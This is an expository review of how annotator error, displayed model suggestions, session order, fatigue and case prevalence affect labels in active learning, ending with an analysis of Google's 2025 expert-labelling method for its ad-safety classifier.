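Relabelling can correct errors if annotators are right more often than not. Suppose that each label is correct with probability $p$ and that annotators err independently. The majority of $2N+1$ labels is then correct with probability

$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \binom{2N+1}{i}\, p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^i$$

Each term is the probability of getting exactly $i$ wrong labels, and the sum covers every case in which the wrong labels are a minority. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) gives this formula. It extends a 2008 paper by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis. The table applies the formula to examples of different difficulty.

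| Chance that one label is right | Majority of three is right | Labels needed for 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 3 |
| 80% | 90% | 7 |
| 70% | 78% | about 15 |
| 60% | 65% | about 65 |
| 55% | 57% | about 270 |

Relabelling is cheap for easy examples but very expensive for the hardest ones. The money spent on 270 labels for one example would buy three labels each for 90 others. More labels also can't settle a real difference of opinion or correct a misunderstanding that most annotators share.

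Even when relabelling works, new examples may be a better use of the money. Ipeirotis and colleagues simulated both options on a dataset of mushrooms. With 100 examples and annotators who were right 60% of the time, relabelling improved the model more. With 50 examples and annotators who were right 80% of the time, new examples were better, because relabelling soon made the labels on the 50 nearly perfect and the model needed more varied examples. Lin, Mausam and Weld argue in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* that one label per example often gives the more accurate classifier, and that the choice depends on how flexible the classifier is, how accurate the annotators are and how large the budget is.

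### Choosing which labels to check

Ipeirotis and colleagues found that relabelling the examples on which annotators are most divided eventually does worse than relabelling all examples equally. Under this rule, annotators keep relabelling an example with 600 positive and 400 negative labels, even though the majority is almost certainly right if annotators are better than chance. Nobody rechecks an example with three identical wrong labels, because those labels show no disagreement.

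They replaced the size of the split with the probability that the majority is wrong, given the labels so far and no prior knowledge of annotators' accuracy. This probability is 31% for two labels against one, 6% for three against none, and practically zero for 600 against 400.

They also trained a model on the noisy labels and looked for training examples it was still uncertain about. This worked well when the labels were very noisy, because a wrong label tends to conflict with the labels of similar examples, which makes the model less certain about all of them. The benefit was much smaller when they scored each example with a model that had not seen its label, as ordinary active learning does. A conflict with similar examples is therefore a better sign that a label needs checking than closeness to the boundary.

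Combining the two scores worked best. With annotators who were right 60% of the time, it gave an average area under the ROC curve of 0.823 across eight datasets, compared with 0.770 for relabelling everything equally. This area is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In all these simulations, annotators were equally accurate on every example, so the results don't show how well the method works when errors concentrate on borderline cases.

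*Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) studies a learner that can either relabel an old example or label a new one. Standard uncertainty sampling can get stuck when it has this choice. If the example closest to the boundary already has a label, the method selects it for another label. The new label usually agrees with the old one, so the majority label and therefore the model stay the same, and the method selects the same example again.

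Their solution, impact sampling, selects the label that could change the most predictions. For an example that already has labels, it divides the possible change by the number of further labels needed to reverse the majority. An example with two matching labels would need three opposing ones, so its possible change is divided by three. Repeated agreement therefore lowers an example's priority, and the learner selects others. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the new methods significantly outperformed traditional active learning.

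### When to relabel, escalate or skip

Relabelling suits examples that annotators usually label correctly. When ordinary annotators are close to guessing, hiring an expert can be much cheaper. If crowdworkers are right 60% of the time, it takes about 40 of their labels to match one from an expert who is right 90% of the time. If the crowdworkers are also right 90% of the time, one of their labels is as good as one of the expert's.

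A small pilot can indicate which situation applies. If annotators err independently and are right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, three of them will all agree on 73% of examples. If they are right 60% of the time, all three will agree on only 28%. The pilot should use examples chosen by the selection rule, because annotators may be more accurate on a random sample.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) automate the decision to escalate with an algorithm that learns where a cheap annotator is likely to differ from a reliable one, and requests the reliable annotator's label only there. Ahadi and colleagues prove that when a team labels each example once, giving the most uncertain examples to the most accurate annotators minimizes the highest error probability in the batch. This result assumes that annotators who are more accurate overall are also more accurate on the uncertain examples.

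Skipping an example makes sense when nobody available can label it reliably or the model can't learn from the label. In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) developed a method that drops suspect labels and samples similar examples to replace them. It is designed for selection rules that aim to cover the whole pool with a few labels per class. Under these rules, each labelled example represents its neighbours, so one wrong label can misrepresent a whole area. The method trains several simple models on different parts of the labelled data and marks a label as suspect if fewer than half of them predict that label. The area around the example then counts as uncovered, and the rule samples from it again.

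Shafir and colleagues prefer this to relabelling because they expect the same annotator to repeat the mistake, and because a large pool usually contains similar examples. The second reason is weaker for borderline cases, since an example's neighbours may be just as hard to label. They therefore added a version that gives areas around suspect labels less priority. If 40% of labels look suspect, those areas count for 60% of their normal weight. On a set of photographs where 40.2% of the human labels were wrong, this version generally did slightly better than both the simpler method and the original selection rule.

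A filter like this can also discard correct labels. A rare exception, such as a harmless comment that quotes an insult, disagrees with its neighbours just as a mistake does. Shafir and colleagues found that one of their filters sometimes greatly overestimated the number of errors. To limit the damage, they return at least a tenth of the suspect labels, chosen at random, before selecting the next batch.

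## Displayed guesses, long sessions and the mix of cases: how the procedure changes labels

A simulation can assign each example a fixed error rate, but real annotators' error rates also depend on the procedure, including whether the screen shows the model's guess and what the annotator has just been looking at. Active learning tends to change both. The model already has a prediction for every example it selects, so it is tempting to display that prediction and ask only for corrections. A selected batch also contains a different mix of cases from the pool.

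### Correcting a parser's output

Linguists often build annotated text collections by having people correct annotations made by software. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether the software's annotations sway the people who correct them. They used taggers and parsers, which mark each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the type of dependency.

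Five students with linguistics training worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. They had trained for two months and then spent five months on annotation of this kind. For each sentence, the researchers gave the five students different jobs at random:

1. One annotated the sentence from scratch.
2. Another corrected that annotation.
3. Another corrected the output of a parser called Turbo.
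4. Another corrected the output of a parser called RBG.
5. The last judged the three finished versions wherever they differed.

Neither the correctors nor the judge knew whether a person or a parser had produced what they saw. Correctors had to remove a mark beside each word to approve it, so they couldn't approve a word by skipping it.

This gave three reference versions of the same sentences. The table shows how often each parser got both the dependency and its type right when scored against each version.

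| Reference version | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, corrected | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo output, corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG output, corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers score the same against annotations that people make from scratch. Each scores about six or seven points higher when the reference is its own corrected output. Even with the other parser's corrected output as the reference, each scores two or three points higher than against the from-scratch annotations, presumably because the parsers share some tendencies that the correctors leave in place.

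The judges' choices are evidence against the idea that a higher score means the parser was right and the person who started from scratch was wrong. They preferred the human version in 62% to 64% of its disagreements with the corrected Turbo output, and in 57% to 61% of those with the corrected RBG output. The loss of quality came mostly from choices that only one parser had made. When a corrector had approved one of these, the judges preferred the human alternative 74% to 85% of the time, compared with 52% to 58% when both parsers had made the same choice.

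Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the labels on which several parsers agree and fill in the rest from scratch, but they did not test this. Under query by committee, people following this rule would label nearly all the selected examples from scratch, because the models disagree about them.

### Why a shared suggestion raises agreement

Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected the same software's output. Some of that increase may reflect more accurate tags, since a good suggestion prevents slips, but agreement can rise even when accuracy falls.

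Suppose that two annotators are each right 70% of the time on a set of borderline yes-or-no cases, and that their errors are independent. They agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the cases. Then both are shown the same suggested label for each case. The suggestion is right 60% of the time, and each annotator accepts it without thinking in 60% of cases and otherwise judges as before. Each annotator's accuracy drops to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 64%. When the suggestion is right, each annotator is right 88% of the time, and they agree on 79% of those cases. When it is wrong, each is right only 28% of the time, and they agree on 60%. Overall agreement rises to 71% even though accuracy has fallen, so a team that looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude that the suggestions had helped.

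To measure agreement without this problem, Berzak and colleagues had two people annotate each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, then had two others each correct one of the two versions. Agreement on dependencies and their types was 88.3% before the corrections and 90.3% after. Because the two versions were made independently, correcting them could remove slips without biasing both towards the same answer.

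In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) varied the accuracy of the suggestions. They trained eight versions of a part-of-speech tagger on between 10 and about 38,000 sentences, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand and later retagged them with suggestions, half from the best version and half from one that was 81.6% accurate.

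| Annotator | Accuracy of the suggestions | Annotator's accuracy without them | Annotator's accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| More accurate | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Less accurate | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with both kinds of suggestion, while the more accurate one lost 2.3 points with the weaker suggestions. That loss amounts to only about 12 words, and Fort and Sagot attributed the errors to lapses in concentration because they were so obvious. The second pass also came after practice on the same sentences, which probably makes the suggestions look more helpful than they were. Agreement, measured with a coefficient close to kappa, rose from 0.947 to 0.983 with the best suggestions and was 0.944 with the weaker ones.

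The two annotators took 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to annotate ten sentences by hand, but about 2.5 minutes each with the best suggestions. Among the models that made suggestions, only the one trained on ten sentences left annotators significantly slower than the others did. A team that wants speed therefore has good reason to display even a mediocre model's guesses.

The suggestions also changed the kind of error. The more accurate annotator's mistakes were scattered without suggestions, but with the best suggestions they followed the tagger's tendency to label past participles as adjectives. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer's simulations suggest that consistent errors damage active learning more than scattered ones.

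### Suggestions from language models

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task with more room for interpretation than labelling parts of speech, which mostly has right answers. Crowdworkers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts with no suggestions, and other groups of five saw the themes GPT-4 proposed. The experiment had 410 annotators, including those in a smaller replication with conversations from Boston.

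When the five annotators didn't see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of them chose an average of 40% of the themes it had proposed for an excerpt. When they saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. All five chose the same proposed theme 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the interface had already highlighted the proposed answers.

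Evaluating GPT-4 against those labels would make it look much better than it is. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against the majority that had seen its suggestions. The assisted majority also found the theme of basing vaccination decisions on data in 19 of the 200 excerpts, compared with 4 for the unassisted majority.

These excerpts had no independent reference labels, so the assisted labels may sometimes have been better. A person choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one. But even if the assisted labels were better, they wouldn't be a fair test of GPT-4. The suggestions also saved no time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although the groups with suggestions also had to answer a question about how helpful they were.

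The check questions did not reveal the influence. About 12% of answers to them were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. Schroeder and colleagues had picked questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot agreed. Such questions are good for catching people who aren't reading, but they rarely show whether a suggestion sways someone on a debatable case.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that had supposedly come from an AI system. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure to check against it, such as the company's direct emissions in 2020. The researchers had written all the figures themselves and included deliberate errors. People caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they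 needed to understand the reporting rules to spot.

No group worked without suggestions, so it is unclear whether the 31% reflects deference to the machine. Results for another table suggest that the task was simply hard. The figure displayed there was correct, but only people who understood the difference between two accounting methods could tell. Just 21% accepted it, though deferring to the machine would have meant accepting it.

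Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68% compared with 66%). If disagreeing with the model takes more work than agreeing, the labels will shift towards the model's guesses. People who had expressed more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier also missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the first three figures all correct or all incorrect.

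### Images that a model hands over to people

Unlike these experiments, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) singled out the examples on which a model is unsure. Participants had to say whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A set of models scored each photograph, and a rule passed to people the roughly 1% whose scores fell in a range where the models were less reliable than people.

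The experiment used 80 of these photographs, chosen so that the models were right about exactly half. Each of the 198 participants saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both. The table gives the participants' accuracy. The figures in the right-hand column are approximate because they come from averages over several conditions.

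| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the handover | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the model had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People labelled the photographs more accurately when they were told about the handover, but showing them the guess reduced their accuracy. Bondi and colleagues think the note made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult photograph, but they did not record how long people took. Compared with the 50% expected from coin flipping, the participants' scores show that these photographs were hard for people too. In the original project, individual volunteers had matched the consensus on about 97% of photographs. That comparison is loose because the participants were different and the experiment deliberately included many photographs that the models had got wrong.

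People followed the model's guess most when they were unsure. Showing the guess raised agreement with it by 11.6 percentage points among low-confidence answers and 4.5 points among high-confidence ones.

Wrong guesses also affected accuracy more than right ones. When no message mentioned the handover, a wrong guess lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while a right one raised it by 5.1. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to how often people agreed with the model without seeing its guess. About 70% of unaided answers matched the model on photographs it classified correctly, compared with only 45% on those it got wrong, so a wrong guess could change more people's answers than a right one.

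Together, these two effects imply that if the model is right with probability $p$, showing its guess changes accuracy by $5.1p - 8.7(1-p)$ points, which is positive only when $p$ is above roughly 63%. The model was right on about 58% of the photographs it would have handed over, so showing its guesses in real use would reduce accuracy by less than one point. But uncertainty sampling selects examples with predicted probabilities near 50%, and if those probabilities are at all accurate, the model's guesses on these examples will be right less than 63% of the time. Its guesses on the rest of the pool could still be well worth showing.

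The 63% was measured on this task with these participants, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every dataset or level of expertise. Two experts who took the same test also did better when told of the handover, though their other results differed slightly. The result is consistent with the Uspanteko study, where uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection only for the non-expert who saw suggestions.

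A team can also show the guess only after annotators have made their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, did this with a language model's output. The output helped identify cases that people had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) proposes showing reviewers two conflicting model outputs so that they can't simply accept a single suggestion. However, reviewers might still be anchored to the pair if both outputs are wrong.

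### The previous example and the length of the session

With no suggestion on the screen, an annotator's own last answer can still have an influence. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for this in existing collections of crowdsourced labels. They predicted each label $Y_t$ from the label the same person had just given and from a reference label for the current example:

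$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold}_t + \text{noise}$$

If people judged each example on its own merits, $\beta_1$ would be zero. For yes-or-no labels, Mathur and colleagues used the logistic version of this equation, in which the coefficients apply to the logarithm of the odds.

One task was to decide which of two events in a text had happened first. Among workers with at least 60% accuracy, $\beta_1$ was −0.57, so a worker who had just given one answer was less likely to give it again. The odds of giving it were multiplied by $e^{-0.57}$, or about 0.57. If a worker would label an example "yes" 50% of the time after a "no", the chance falls to 36% after a "yes". For a clear example, where the chance after a "no" is 95%, it falls only to about 91%. The logistic equation builds in this difference, but a small influence plausibly matters most where the evidence is evenly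 balanced. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, $\beta_1$ was −0.17.

One explanation is the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect even short runs to be mixed. Another is contrast, in which a strong case makes the next one look weak.

Ratings of machine translation showed the opposite pattern. A translation received a slightly higher score if it followed a good one. Averaging workers' scores did little to remove this effect, because everyone had seen the translations in the same order. The gap between translations that followed a good one and those that followed a bad one was 0.18 standard deviations for a single worker's scores and still 0.12 for the average of fifteen. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the effects cancel out in the average. This costs nothing and also applies to batches selected by active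 learning, which software might otherwise present to everyone from most to least uncertain.

The translation workers rated 100 sentences per task, so Mathur and colleagues could follow the effect through a session. For reliable workers, $\beta_1$ was 0.044 in the first third, 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. This looks like people settling into a scale, and it is the reverse of what fatigue would produce. (Workers whom the quality checks had rejected were far more swayed by the previous item, and showed no such improvement.)

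Other measurements show people warming up. Beck and colleagues' participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. Fort and Sagot's two annotators agreed slightly more on sentences 301 to 400 than on the first hundred. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) uses labelling times to put the end of the warm-up at about 25 tweets. The data also contain possible signs of fatigue in the later tweets, which is one reason the analysis leaves them out.

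Unpleasant material may tire people sooner. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one annotator said they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech, but not during other tasks. Another said that on some days, annoyance at how sensitive people have become might be enough to make them label a tweet "not hate speech". These are recollections and give no error rate. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which compares five screen layouts for labelling offensive tweets, suggests that order and fatigue may explain its results but tests neither.

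Mortágua's master's dissertation, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (2025), proposed a recommender system for choosing who labels an example. It ranks the available annotators by their past accuracy, current mood and current fatigue. On five standard datasets, including MNIST and a set of breast cancer records, this led to fewer labelling errors than ranking without mood and fatigue. The trained models also improved, but by less.

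All the annotators were simulated. Mortágua gave each one a daily rhythm of mood and energy based on research into sleep and work, and assumed that fatigue worsened performance by 2% in one set of runs and 4% in another. The system therefore did better when it accounted for a factor that the simulation had made important. Whether the method is worth using depends on how much real annotators' accuracy falls over a day, which Mortágua assumed. A real system would also need to find out how tired or cheerful its annotators are, which they may not want to tell an employer.

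### When clear cases become rare

Even fully alert annotators can shift their standards when the mix of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout, while for the other that share fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th and 350th dots.

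By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The change was largest in the middle of the range. It persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, when they told people to stay consistent, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. An abrupt drop had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots instead increased from 6% to 50%, people called fewer dots blue.

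Levari and colleagues found the same widening with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. They also began to reject ambiguous research proposals once unethical ones became rare.

The predicted effect on active learning depends on how the selected batch differs from what the annotator saw earlier. If 5% of the comments in a moderation pool break the rules but half of those in a selected batch do, violations go from rare to common, as in the reversed experiment. Annotators are therefore likely to narrow the category and let through some borderline comments that they would have flagged in a random batch.

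For example, suppose that each comment has a severity between 0 and 1 and that the policy sets the threshold for flagging at 0.5. Suppose also that an annotator's own threshold is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the policy's threshold and 20% on the average severity of recent comments. In a random batch with an average severity of 0.2, the annotator's threshold is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. In a selected batch with an average of 0.5, it is 0.5. The annotator therefore flags a comment with a severity of 0.47 in the random batch but not in the selected one.

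This could distort an evaluation, because teams usually draw the test set at random and the training set by selection. Comments between 0.44 and 0.5 would count as violations in the test set and as harmless in the training set. Some of the model's apparent errors would then come from this difference in labels.

The category should widen when the model's boundary is in the wrong place. Suppose an early model puts it at 0.3. The batch then consists mostly of mild comments, true violations become rare, and the annotator's working line moves down to 0.46. If the model learns that line and selects its next batch there, the working line moves to 0.492, and then to 0.498. In this case the drift corrects itself, but the early, stricter labels stay in the training data.

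If violations make up half of both the random and the selected batches, and selection removes only the clear cases on each side, the experiments give no strong reason to expect a shift in either direction. Levari and colleagues never removed the clear cases from both ends at once. It is also unknown how far a written policy with examples would keep annotators' standards steady, since the word "blue" comes with no such definition.

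In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the direction of the shift depends on feedback. They reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People who received no feedback widened the category "blue", as before. People who were told after each answer whether they were right narrowed it, and even missed some of the bluest dots.

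Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they are answering "blue" and compensate by saying it more often, while people with feedback notice their errors instead. The mix of errors depends on how rare blue dots are. If someone gets 10% of each kind of dot wrong, 100 dots that are half blue produce five missed blue dots and five false alarms. If only ten are blue, there is one miss and nine false alarms, so someone who sees these errors would have reason to say "blue" less often. Most annotators get little feedback, so the widening of the rare category is more relevant to them. A team that corrects annotators often may see the category narrow instead.

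Long runs of clear, harmless cases can also lead to errors because they dull attention, as reviewers who screen mostly harmless advertisements find. Lyu and colleagues cite a simulated baggage search in which people missed guns and knives considerably more often when these appeared in 2% of bags than in 50%. They add that expert radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. For a rare kind of violation, then, a random batch is not a neutral standard of comparison, because annotators may miss obvious violations in it that they would have caught in a selected batch.

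### Separating fatigue from difficulty

If accuracy falls during a selected batch, the examples may be hard, or the annotator may be tired from a run of hard examples. The astronomy and Uspanteko studies kept fatigue out of the comparison, so neither can show how labelling only selected examples affects an annotator. Testing this would require one group to label only selected examples and a comparable group to label only random ones.

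The tweet study comes fairly close. It compares classifiers trained on easy tweets with classifiers trained on hard ones, separately for the early and late parts of annotators' sessions. But it sorts tweets that people had already labelled instead of assigning some annotators to hard tweets and others to easy ones.

A suitable experiment would assign annotators at random to selected, random or mixed batches, and place the same probe examples in all of them. Half the probes would be borderline and half clear, all with labels that experts had settled beforehand. Each annotator would see some probes early and some late, with the order shuffled separately for each person. Each effect then has its own comparison:

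| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | borderline and clear probes, same group, same part of the session |
| Fatigue or practice | early and late probes of the same kind, same group |
| Extra fatigue from selected batches | change from early to late in the selected group, compared with the random group |
| Shift in standards | share of borderline probes flagged as violations in each group |

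The experimenters should select the batch in advance and shuffle it. In live active learning the model keeps changing, so examples may get harder as the session goes on, which makes the effects of time and difficulty hard to separate. The study of email anomalies had this flaw.

Each group needs about 1,100 late probe labels to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 75% accuracy on late probes. At 20 late probes per person, this requires 55 people per group, or more if some people are much more accurate than others. Showing that the change over time differs between groups would take roughly twice as many people, because the early probes have sampling error too.

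### Mixed batches, breaks and check items

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence for mixed batches is indirect. Levari and colleagues' comparison group saw a constant mix of dots, and its judgements at the end of 1,000 trials were almost identical to those at the start. That suggests keeping the share of clear violations and clear harmless cases roughly constant from batch to batch. Some labels then go to examples from which the model learns little. A team can partly make up for this by drawing the additional examples at random from the pool and using them to test the model. Annotators then also apply the same standard to the training and test examples.

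The same comparison group also provides mild evidence for regular breaks. Participants could rest after every 50 dots, and the contrast between their answers to blue and purple dots didn't fade, as it would have if they had grown tired and started answering at random. But each dot was on screen for only half a second, and the experiment had no group without breaks. Very short sessions could do harm, because the warm-up Mathur and colleagues measured lasted dozens of items, and annotators might have to repeat part of it each time they return.

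There is better evidence for using check items to find unreliable workers. Each 100-item translation task that Mathur and colleagues analysed included ten repeated translations, ten deliberately damaged ones and ten written by a human expert. Workers who failed these checks had a $\beta_1$ of 0.192, compared with 0.030 for the good workers, so the checks removed the workers most swayed by the previous item.

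For checking borderline labels, repeated items work better than items with known answers, because a team can measure an annotator's consistency even when nobody is sure of the right label. They can't expose a mistake that the annotator makes both times. They also have to include borderline examples, because check questions with obvious answers failed to detect the influence of GPT-4's suggestions. Ten repeated items are far too few to track one person. The Uspanteko non-expert was about nine points less consistent on uncertain clauses than on random ones, and detecting a gap of that size reliably takes nearly 300 repeated labels for each type of clause.

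Lyu and colleagues propose mixing cases with known answers into radiologists' work and telling the radiologists immediately whether they were right. In their experiments, feedback on every answer stopped people from widening the category but made them miss more of the rare targets. The researchers note that the effect of occasional feedback is unknown. If a team gives annotators feedback on items with known answers, the share of violations among those items could shift the annotators' standards.

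## Google's ad-safety classifier in 2025: expert labels on borderline ads

Google's ad-safety team sent the ads its model had trouble classifying to policy experts, and used a few hundred of their labels in place of about 100,000 from crowdworkers (Krause and Chang, 2025, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*). This method changes the annotators, whereas shuffled batches and check items are ways of getting better labels from the same ones.

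Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, and experts can review only a tiny share of what passes through such a system. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) cites limited human review capacity as a reason to let a language model do most of the labelling.

### Finding pairs of ads on either side of the boundary

The process runs in rounds:

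1. A language model that has seen few or no labelled examples receives a description of the violation, such as clickbait, and labels a large stock of ads.
2. An algorithm clusters the "clickbait" ads and the "harmless" ads separately. Where a cluster of one kind overlaps a cluster of the other, the model is probably confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the algorithm finds the ads that lie closest together but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the experts, those that cover more of the search space take priority.
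4. Experts label the ads in these pairs.
5. A random split puts some of the expert labels into a training set and the rest into an evaluation set. The model trains on the first and starts the next round.
6. The rounds end when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when its agreement stops improving.

Baum and Lang's 1992 procedure also searched between two examples with opposite labels, but it had people label blends of the two, whereas Google's experts label only real ads.

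Taking pairs also makes violations common in the batch, because the model called one ad in each pair clickbait. About 40% of the final expert labels were positive, although less than 1% of ads in production are clickbait. To find 160 violations (40% of 400) by random sampling, experts would have to read more than 16,000 ads.

### The scores

Krause and Chang tested the process on an easier and a harder policy task, ranked by how well experts agreed. They fine-tuned two language models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on each task. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task, of which roughly 5% were positive. All the scores in the table are Cohen's kappas.

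| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled ads for training | 400–450 | about 250 |
| Expert-labelled ads for evaluation | about 250 | about 150 |
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

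The larger model improved a lot, while the smaller one performed about as well as before with a tiny fraction of the labels. These experiments reduced the training data by a factor of about 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold figure in the title comes from larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang report no scores.

The method needed fewer labels, but each one was more expensive. Two experts rated each ad, so the easier task took at least 1,300 expert judgements, counting the evaluation ads, and the harder one took about 800. On those figures, using experts saved money as long as an expert judgement cost less than 75 times as much as a crowd label on the easier task, or 125 times as much on the harder one.

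Every model stopped improving well short of the experts' level, and the best ones agreed with the experts about as well as the crowd did (0.56 against 0.59, and 0.38 against 0.41).

The kappas are easier to interpret as rates of disagreement. If 40% of the selected ads are violations and everyone labels ads as violations equally often, two experts disagreed on about 9% of ads in the easier task and 11% in the harder one. Crowd labels differed from expert labels on about 20% and 28%, respectively. So these ads, chosen because they were hard for a model to classify, were fairly clear to experts and much less clear to the crowd. This is plausible because the model began with few or no examples, so its boundary between violations and other ads may have been far from the experts' boundary. The selected ads may have become harder for experts too as the model improved, but an average over all the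 rounds can't show this.

Collecting several crowd labels per ad might also close part of the gap between crowd and experts. In Hakimi and colleagues' German TikTok study, the expert's kappa averaged 0.65 with individual crowdworkers and was 0.73 with the crowd's majority label.

The evaluation sets are small. With 250 ads, a kappa near 0.56 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.1, and with 150 ads the margin is about 0.15. The gain of 0.15 on the harder task could therefore be partly due to chance, although testing both models on the same ads would make the comparison more precise.

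### What else changed

Krause and Chang attribute the gains to both careful selection and high-quality labels. Their experiment can't show how much each contributed, because the annotators, the choice of ads and the share of violations all changed at once. Some of the published figures do narrow the possible explanations.

A model that copied the crowd perfectly would have scored about 0.59 and 0.41 on the selected ads. The larger model, trained on crowd labels, scored 0.36 and 0.23. The crowd's mistakes on borderline ads therefore can't fully explain the model's low scores, since it had not learned the crowd's standard. The model may have been too small, or the crowd-labeled training set may have contained too few ads near the boundary.

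A shortage of violations is a less likely reason, because 5% of 100,000 is 5,000 positive labels, about thirty times as many as the experts supplied for training. But many of those 5,000 could have been wrong. If 4,000 of the 100,000 ads really were violations, and the crowd caught 75% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ads, it would have flagged 4,920 ads. Of those, 39% would have been harmless, even though 97% of all the crowd's labels were right. Errors like these come mostly from lapses on ordinary ads rather than from difficulty with borderline ones.

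The share of violations also affects evaluation. A model trained on data with 5% positives learns to flag few ads, which lowers its score on a test set where 40% are positive. For example, a model that catches 40% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ads would have a kappa of 0.38 on such a test set. If its scores for the two kinds of ad follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold could let it catch 71% of violations while wrongly flagging 20% of harmless ads, and kappa would rise to 0.51 with no further training. It is unknown whether the threshold lowered the crowd-trained models' scores here, but this would be easy to check by scoring them at several thresholds. It would also be useful to score both models on random production ads, where violations are rare.

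The baseline also may not have needed 100,000 labels. If 1,000 crowd labels would have produced the same 0.36, most of the reduction in data did not come from the choice of ads the experts saw. The amount of data needed also depends on the training method. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning needed 10 to 100 times less data than ordinary fine-tuning on moderation tasks.

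The most useful missing comparison would train a model on crowd labels for the same ads that the experts labelled, so that only the annotators differ. This may need no new labels, because Krause and Chang already have crowd labels for those ads, which they used to calculate the crowd's kappa. The opposite control, expert labels on ads chosen without regard to the boundary, would cost more. It would also have to match the 40% share of violations, for instance by sampling at random from known violations and known harmless ads. Otherwise, it would again confuse the effect of borderline selection with that of class balance.

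### The rule that kappa must exceed 0.8

Krause and Chang say that in their experience labels need a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowdsourced data reliably. Their results fit this loosely. The larger model improved on the harder task even though kappa there was only 0.78, while the smaller model gained almost nothing on the easier task, where kappa was 0.81. Even if the harder task's kappa were calculated from all 400 or so of its expert-labelled ads, its margin of error would be about 0.06, so the sample is too small to show that the two tasks fall on different sides of 0.8.

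The raw agreement needed to meet a fixed kappa threshold also varies between batches, because kappa depends on class balance. A kappa of 0.8 requires about 90% agreement when 40% of the ads are positive, and 99.6% when 1% are.

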